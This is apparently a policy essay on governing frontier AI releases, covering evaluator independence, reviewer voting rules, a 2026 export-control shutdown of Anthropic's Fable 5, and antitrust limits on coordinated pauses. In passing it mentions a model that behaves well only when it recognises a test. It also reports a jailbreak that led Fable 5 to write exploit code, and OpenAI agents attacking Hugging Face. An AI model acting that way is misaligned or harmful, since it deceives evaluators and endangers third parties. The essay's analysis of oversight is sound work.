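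Bass's evidence is weakest on the link to METR. The claim that Anthropic pays METR is false on the available evidence. METR states that it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier laboratories for evaluations. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". METR does use significant free access to the companies' models.

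Bass could have used other links. METR's list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much of whose money has come from Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't establish what they own today, or that either has influenced a finding. METR could clear up most of the matter by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking each to declare any holdings in AI companies.

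Gyges's argument relies less on money. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has difficulty avoiding such ties because most people able to judge a frontier model could also work at a frontier laboratory, and they tend to know one another.

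METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical enough to count against the charge that it favours the company. They don't fully rebut Bass's argument, because he also thinks alarming findings help Anthropic by creating demand for regulation. His theory fits both praise and criticism, so it is hard to test with METR's reports. It would be more useful for an evaluator with different personal ties and donors to examine the same evidence.

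### How many reviewers must agree

Asking several reviewers reduces the influence of any one of them, but the effect depends on how a regime combines their answers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of deciding which projects go ahead: a hierarchy, where every level must approve a project, and a polyarchy, where any one decision-maker's approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

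Suppose three reviewers work independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. If all three must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%. A safe model gets through only when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule blocks 27.1% of safe models. If two approvals are enough, the chance that an unsafe model gets through and the chance that a safe model is blocked are both 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 models, 10 of them unsafe.

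| Approval needed | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked | Unsafe approved per 1,000 | Safe blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10% | 10% | 1 | 99 |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.01 | 268 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.28 | 28 |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers blocks fewer safe models and stops more unsafe ones than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring all three to approve, rather than two, blocks about 890 more safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops. If wrongly blocking a safe model costs $100 million, the delay cost in the earlier permit example, unanimity is worthwhile only when an unsafe release would do more than about $89 billion of harm.

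Competition between verifiers can create the any-one rule by accident. If a developer whose model fails with one verifier can take it to another, at least one of three verifiers will pass 27.1% of unsafe models, and at least one of five will pass 41%. A licensing law should therefore either require developers to disclose earlier failures or assign each developer a verifier. The same problem arises between countries when a model that one government blocks can go on sale in another and its effects cross the border.

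Votes also limit what a dishonest reviewer can do. Suppose an official persuades one of the three reviewers to reject a particular company's model whatever the evidence. Under unanimity, the model is always rejected. Under two of three, it passes if both other reviewers approve, which they do for 81% of safe models. If the company itself corrupts one reviewer, an unsafe model passes 1% of the time under unanimity and 19% under two of three. Anyone who controls two reviewers can block the model under either rule and can get it approved under two of three.

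### When three reviewers amount to one

These figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in some share of cases all three rely on the same evidence and give the same answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. In the remaining cases they work independently.

| Share of cases with a common answer | All three must approve: unsafe approved | All three must approve: safe blocked | Two of three: either mistake |
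|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 25.4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even if the reviewers share an answer in only one case out of ten, requiring unanimous approval lets through eleven times as many unsafe models as it would if they were fully independent. If they always share an answer, the second and third reviewers add expense without catching any more unsafe models.

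If several reviewers make the same mistake, it most likely comes from the developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Three reviewers who had read only Anthropic's public risk report in August would all have started from the same understatement. A model that recognises a standard test and behaves well during it could also mislead all three. It would be safer to have one reviewer work from raw internal data, another design new tests without showing them to the developer, and a third interview staff.

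Reviewers who look separate may share a source of money. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, so a regime that used both could not assume they were independent of each other. Three non-profits that depend on the same few philanthropists might all hesitate over the same finding, and three auditors who all hope for Anthropic's next contract have similar reasons to go easy on the company. Government pressure can also influence all the reviewers in the same way, for example if one minister appoints them all. A regime can reduce these shared influences by giving reviewers separate budgets and appointing bodies, and by having them record their conclusions before they see each other's.

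A designer could also require more votes for longer stops. Any one reviewer could hold a release for a few days, but the hold would lapse unless a second reviewer agreed. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a safe model would face a short hold 27.1% of the time and a longer stop 2.8% of the time. A single hostile reviewer could still delay a release by a few days, so the law would need to prevent that reviewer from imposing another hold on the same evidence.

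## Limiting the government's power to stop a release

When the US government first forced a frontier model off the market, in June 2026, no American law divided up the decision in this way. The Commerce Secretary used export controls, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models. In March, the Defense Department had used procurement law against the same developer, Anthropic. The two cases show what officials can do to one company when the law gives them wide discretion. Anyone designing release controls can use them to check which safeguards would have made a difference.

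### A voluntary scheme with a secret test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software:

1. Agencies design a classified test of these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
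2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

The 30 days run before the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. The order also sets no criteria for choosing the partners, although being chosen is a commercial advantage.

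Section 3 expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But the order preserves every power departments have under other laws, including export control, and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

Companies had some influence on the executive order's text. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the version he signed as narrower than the draft.

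The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. A White House official confirmed in early August that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the test and its thresholds are secret. The framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no later release had come to light by early December.

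Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to fail them. There is much less reason to hide the procedure. A newcomer cannot find out how long a review takes or who can overrule the NSA's director, while three of its largest competitors have read a draft. The White House has been more open about September's accord, but the deadlines it announced on 3 December apply to the companies and do not limit officials. The companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have board committees review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

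### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations that defend critical systems could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable.

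Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Some of the times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and others from Anthropic's statements.

| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
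|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. At their suggestion he then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who requires government approval before any foreign national uses either model |
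| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington have reached an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so Lutnick's letter also covered foreigners living there, including those employed by Anthropic. He did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

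The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks, then advising the White House, said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics and the government had provided only verbal evidence. These accounts are partly compatible, since Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model because he thought the evidence was trivial.

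How dangerous the jailbreak was matters more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the exploit task on at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from an attacker. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

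The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

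Amazon stood to both gain and lose from a shutdown. It develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about all frontier models, and executives from other technology companies also raised concerns about Fable 5, according to The Decoder. None of this suggests that Amazon set out to hurt Anthropic. The procedure was still poor, because the warning came from a company with a stake in the outcome and no rule required anyone independent to check it before Lutnick acted.

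### What Anthropic agreed to

According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, seen by Reuters, cited Anthropic's agreement to proactively detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. In public, he wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company made four further commitments:

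- earlier and wider government access to important new models and their safeguards;
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Of Anthropic's commitments, only the filter fixed the fault. The others are sensible, and some build on work Anthropic was already doing, but a company can't easily refuse such requests while its best product is off the market. Anthropic also promised early access, which the executive order had treated as voluntary. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late July it was still unclear whether the framework would be truly voluntary. A developer thinking of staying out now has to consider that it might get a letter like Lutnick's.

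The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. But because judicial review of export controls is so limited, Anthropic would have had to rely on narrower arguments, probably with its models switched off while it waited for a ruling.

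### Warning customers away

A government can also hurt a developer by restricting who may use the developer's products. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. According to Herrera and Nolan, no US business had received that label before.

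The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could still train and release models, but its competitors could sell to customers it could not. A contractor that could not easily separate its military and civilian work might stop using Claude altogether.

Hegseth made designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the one made under a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

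On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had opposed a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use.

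The department can reasonably refuse to depend on software that might decline a task in combat, including contractors' systems that run on Claude. The majority accepted that no milder measure was available. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could also let officials act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

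On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

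### Which safeguards would have helped

**Published criteria.** Every current model has some jailbreaks, and Anthropic could not have known in advance which kind would lead the government to act. Officials could publish a standard for stopping a model while keeping the test questions secret. The standard could, for instance, require that a jailbreak give attackers significantly more help than other available models do. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on added capability. But these companies would be rating flaws in their own products, so a public body should decide what score justifies stopping a model.

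A written statement of the evidence would have committed officials to a specific reason. Anthropic, which by Friday evening had seen a report it believed was behind the order, could have responded to a claim about a particular vulnerability. If officials were mainly worried about the South Korean company, they would have had to say so, and cutting off that customer would have resolved the concern.

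The order's scope was poorly matched to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. It also made little sense to take Mythos 5 from vetted defenders because of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block more cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 until it fixed the flaw, while leaving other uses alone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A large company can afford such controls more easily than a start-up, so an order's scope also affects competition.

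**Notice.** A 90-minute deadline leaves time to switch a model off but hardly any to dispute the reason. In the supply-chain case, the department did not follow certain procedures that the law required before it excluded a company, and the appeals court treated this as harmless error. A law that requires officials to give notice should therefore specify what happens if they don't, for instance that the order lapses.

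**Equal treatment.** An official said on 13 June that the government was unlikely to extend the controls to other AI companies because the order was specific to Anthropic's response, according to a headline summary in The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. A company's refusal to fix a flaw is a fair reason to treat it differently. But if other models could do the same thing, fixing Fable 5 alone would not have removed the danger. The Commerce Department's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could have tested comparable models on the same task. If the results matched, officials would have had to explain why only one model was a threat, although one task would not prove that the models were equally dangerous overall.

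**Prompt independent review.** The courts took almost six months to rule on the first supply-chain designation and almost seven on the second. In that time, a leading developer's competitors could have released several new models. In June, any administrative appeal would have stayed inside the Commerce Department.

**Automatic expiry.** The export controls ended only when Lutnick was satisfied, which gave him an advantage in the negotiations. If they had been set to expire on a fixed date, the government would have had to justify keeping the model off the market, and Anthropic would have had less reason to offer concessions unrelated to the flaw. The supply-chain designation is still in force after nine months.

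The FRONTIER Act includes several of these safeguards, but an order like the one against Fable 5 could begin and end within the 45 days before a developer gets ordinary judicial review.

### When there is no time for a hearing

Officials may reasonably object that attackers could exploit a flaw while lawyers argue about it, or that the evidence would reveal an intelligence source. An official could be allowed to act immediately under an order that expired quickly unless a judge extended it, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval first.

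Fairly weak evidence can justify stopping a release for a few days, but a stop of several weeks should require stronger evidence. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer and its customers $10 million a day and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. A three-day stop costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 3% chance that the model is dangerous. An 18-day stop costs $180 million, so the chance would have to be above 18%.

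An interim order could work like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary can stop a release immediately for 72 hours, after giving the developer a written statement of the danger. Any classified evidence goes to a judge and to developer staff with security clearance.
2. CAISI, or preferably a tester outside the department, tries the same task on comparable models.
3. Before the 72 hours end, the judge hears both sides and can extend the order for up to 14 days, in the narrowest form that deals with the danger.
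4. A longer stop requires a full hearing and a published summary of the reasons. The order lapses if officials miss a deadline, and they cannot issue it again on the same facts.

American law already allows similar arrangements for secret and urgent cases. The Attorney General can authorise emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance before getting a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

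Under these rules, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on Friday 12 June. The first 72 hours would have ended on Monday evening. If an independent tester had confirmed Anthropic's comparison by then, the models could have returned about two weeks earlier than they did. If the judge had still been unsure, the extension could have kept them offline until 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls. Secrecy would probably not have prevented discussion of the jailbreak, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about it.

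Judges may still defer heavily to the government on national security. In the supply-chain case, the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. A law on interim orders should therefore require judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence meets the published standard, and should give them the independent test results.

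## Agreeing on pace without forming a cartel

The June order stopped Anthropic and left its rivals free to carry on. Developers could instead sign a pacing agreement, in which competitors commit to slowing or pausing development under agreed conditions. No official would have to single out one company. But competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break antitrust law, and the companies best placed to sign such an agreement are those with a lead to protect.

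### What the companies would have to settle

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The companies would also have to agree on which work stops, how to verify compliance, and what penalty a company would face for cheating.

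| Term | What it settles | The danger if it is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which test result or event starts the pause | A company can deny that the moment has come |
| Scope | Which models it covers, and whether training, internal use, release and published research all stop | The leader keeps using a dangerous model in-house to build the next one |
| Verification | How each company learns that the others have stopped | Careful companies stop and careless ones don't |
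| Adjudicator | Who decides whether a model has met the trigger | The members argue, or the largest one decides |
| Penalty | What a company loses by breaking the pause | Cheating pays |
| End | Which safeguards, or which date, let work resume | A temporary pause becomes a lasting limit on competition |

Verification and penalties can partly replace each other. In the race between two developers described earlier, cutting corners always scored one point more than taking care. Suppose monitors have probability v of catching a company that breaks the pause, and a company they catch loses F points. Keeping to the pause is then the better choice if v × F is more than 1. If monitors catch half of all violations, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be over 10 points, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

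The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause

The most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

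1. **Test.** Evaluators check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause alone.** When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. **Pause together.** The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. **Investigate.** Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
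5. **Resume.** Work restarts once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The third step keeps a developer from losing ground to rivals when it admits that its own model is dangerous. But it also means that one company's test result stops another company's product, which is where the legal trouble starts. How far the pause reaches depends on the definition of "similar". If the term covers every large language model, one failed test halts the industry, but if it covers only models with the same design, a rival can avoid the pause by building the same capability another way.

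Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

With **voluntary pausing**, each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. This carries little legal risk because antitrust law punishes agreements, and the companies haven't made one. Without an agreement, though, nothing stops a company from changing its mind.

Under a **pausing agreement**, the companies sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another of failures and to pause. The contract could survive a legal challenge, but a court might treat it as a plain agreement to restrict output, which is illegal whatever the reason for it.

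**A mutual auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all the models and tells everyone when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. But the companies have still set up a system in which one company's failed test can hold back another's sales, and a court may care more about that than about the contracts being separate.

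**Legal requirements.** A statute or regulation makes the companies pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

A unilateral promise can turn into an agreement between companies. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally but would need the other project's consent to assist it. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them had stopped competing.

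### What companies proposed in 2026, and what they did

Anthropic's June essay went further than earlier appeals because in it a leading company said that it expected to slow down or pause itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, since a company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in front.

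In July, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the letter's phrase "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but describes the signatories as the laboratories. The difference matters because employees who sign for themselves don't commit their employers to anything.

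Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it proposes three steps. The first is to admit embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified alignment certifications before going further. The companies might also limit training compute, the kinds of training run they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to other governments, including undemocratic ones.

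Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations would not cover the second step, however, because an agreement between companies to cap their training compute goes beyond conversation.

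Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all said they agreed. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Two days later Trump dismissed the calls in a post, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

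The first step has gone furthest, with METR working inside Anthropic since October. OpenAI had already slowed development and paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but it did so alone. No shared trigger, joint auditor or coordinated pause had been made public by early December. The companies seem to have asked for more legal protection than Amodei did in his essay. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" to allow a coordinated slowdown.

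### Why safety may not be a defence

Taken literally, Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws any agreement that restrains trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints and decide most cases under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se and condemn them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a joint pause looks very much like the latter.

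Good intentions don't change how antitrust law classifies an agreement between competitors. In 1990 the Supreme Court found a boycott by lawyers in Washington illegal per se, even though they argued that better pay would mean better representation. The lawyers had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

A pause might not fare much better under the rule of reason. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineering society whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the ruling, a defendant can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. The case for pacing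 AI, that rivalry leads careful companies to cut corners, is uncomfortably close to the argument the Court rejected.

There are two ways around this. Felstead suggests, but doesn't rely on, the argument that a court might see frontier AI as different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The second way is to cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules. A pause run by an independent auditor might qualify by analogy. But the analogy is loose, because AI companies can supply models without pausing together, and the association lost the case even under the rule of reason.

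**The terms and records that make an agreement to pause credible are also proof of an illegal agreement.** A written contract establishes that the companies agreed. Notices of failed tests would show each company acting on news from a rival, monitoring records would show that they all complied, and a penalty clause would show that they intended the agreement to be binding. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a vague understanding, which is the kind most likely to collapse.

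Even a company that expects to win an antitrust case has to consider what happens if it loses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

In the two-developer example, each company gained 2 points when both took care instead of cutting corners. Suppose that customers could prove losses of 1.5 points against each company, and that there is a 50% chance a court would find the agreement illegal. The expected cost of triple damages is 0.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25 points, which exceeds the 2-point gain, so a company does better to stay out. With ordinary damages, the expected cost falls to 0.75 points and joining is worthwhile. Congress could therefore change a company's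 decision by limiting damages to the actual loss, without granting immunity.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News, the plaintiffs argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when the other executives endorsed the essay. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs say it began with the July letter.

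The plaintiffs object to AI companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to slowing down itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. The plaintiffs call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

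Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers built their case from the companies' public statements. That may be the case's main weakness. Executives who agree that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) companies don't break Section 1 merely by behaving alike while each decides for itself. Amodei's request for a waiver helps both sides, because it shows that he knew some coordination could be illegal but also suggests that he had not started it. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption could mean that OpenAI would act with its rivals or that it would act alone. The subscribers will also struggle to prove a loss if no company slowed down.

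No ruling on whether the companies made an illegal agreement had been reported by early December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Other companies can already see from the suit that a few posts supporting a rival's essay can be enough to get them sued.

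### The cartel objection

Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected that companies which want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. David Sacks raised the same worry about regulatory capture in August, over a proposed AI regulator. Some smaller technology companies share it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

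The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes a motive for collusion. Frontier companies lose money because each must keep spending to avoid falling behind, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without losing ground to one another. The article is careless in parts (it treats the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity as a payment to Accenture), but its comparison with railways is good. It argues that railway cartels wanted the law to make companies publish their rates, because a company can't secretly undercut its partners when its rates are public. Embedded evaluators who confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model would also confirm that nobody is breaking the agreement to build a better product.

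Writing from the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. They, too, distinguish between talking about safety and getting immunity for whatever follows.

Felstead replies that he wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion, not a general exemption. That answers the objection to a blanket waiver, but it is a weaker answer to the point about motive, since a pause could be both necessary and profitable. A regulator could partly test for this by looking at spending. If companies move their researchers and chips to safety work during a pause, the pause costs them money. The American Conservative's point about motive is stronger if they simply cut their budgets.

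The critics don't agree about who would gain, either. Ferguson thinks regulation would protect the leading companies, while Trump thinks it would bankrupt them.

A pause that binds only the companies that sign it makes a poor cartel, because customers can go to a developer that did not sign. It is also a poor safety measure if that developer is close behind, because the developer can continue its work. Regulation that binds every developer removes this weakness but also creates the barrier to entry that Ferguson fears. The companies that write the terms should therefore not be the ones that extend them to others.

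### Ways to make a pause lawful

| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Who could still sue over the pause? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | No agreement, so little risk | Nobody with a strong case | Open to any company |
| Agency guidance | Probably only testing and information sharing | States and private plaintiffs | The Justice Department was considering it in the autumn |
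| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepts the terms | States and private plaintiffs | Companies can apply |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Everyone | In force |
| The same act, amended | Yes, for specific dangers | Everyone, but for actual damages only | Proposed by Felstead |
| Banks–Schiff exemption | Depends on its wording | Depends on its wording | Apparently not in the defence bill |
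| Statutory duty to pause | Yes | Nobody, over compliance with the duty | No such law |
| Conditional safe harbour | Yes, while members keep its conditions | Everyone, if they break them | No such law |

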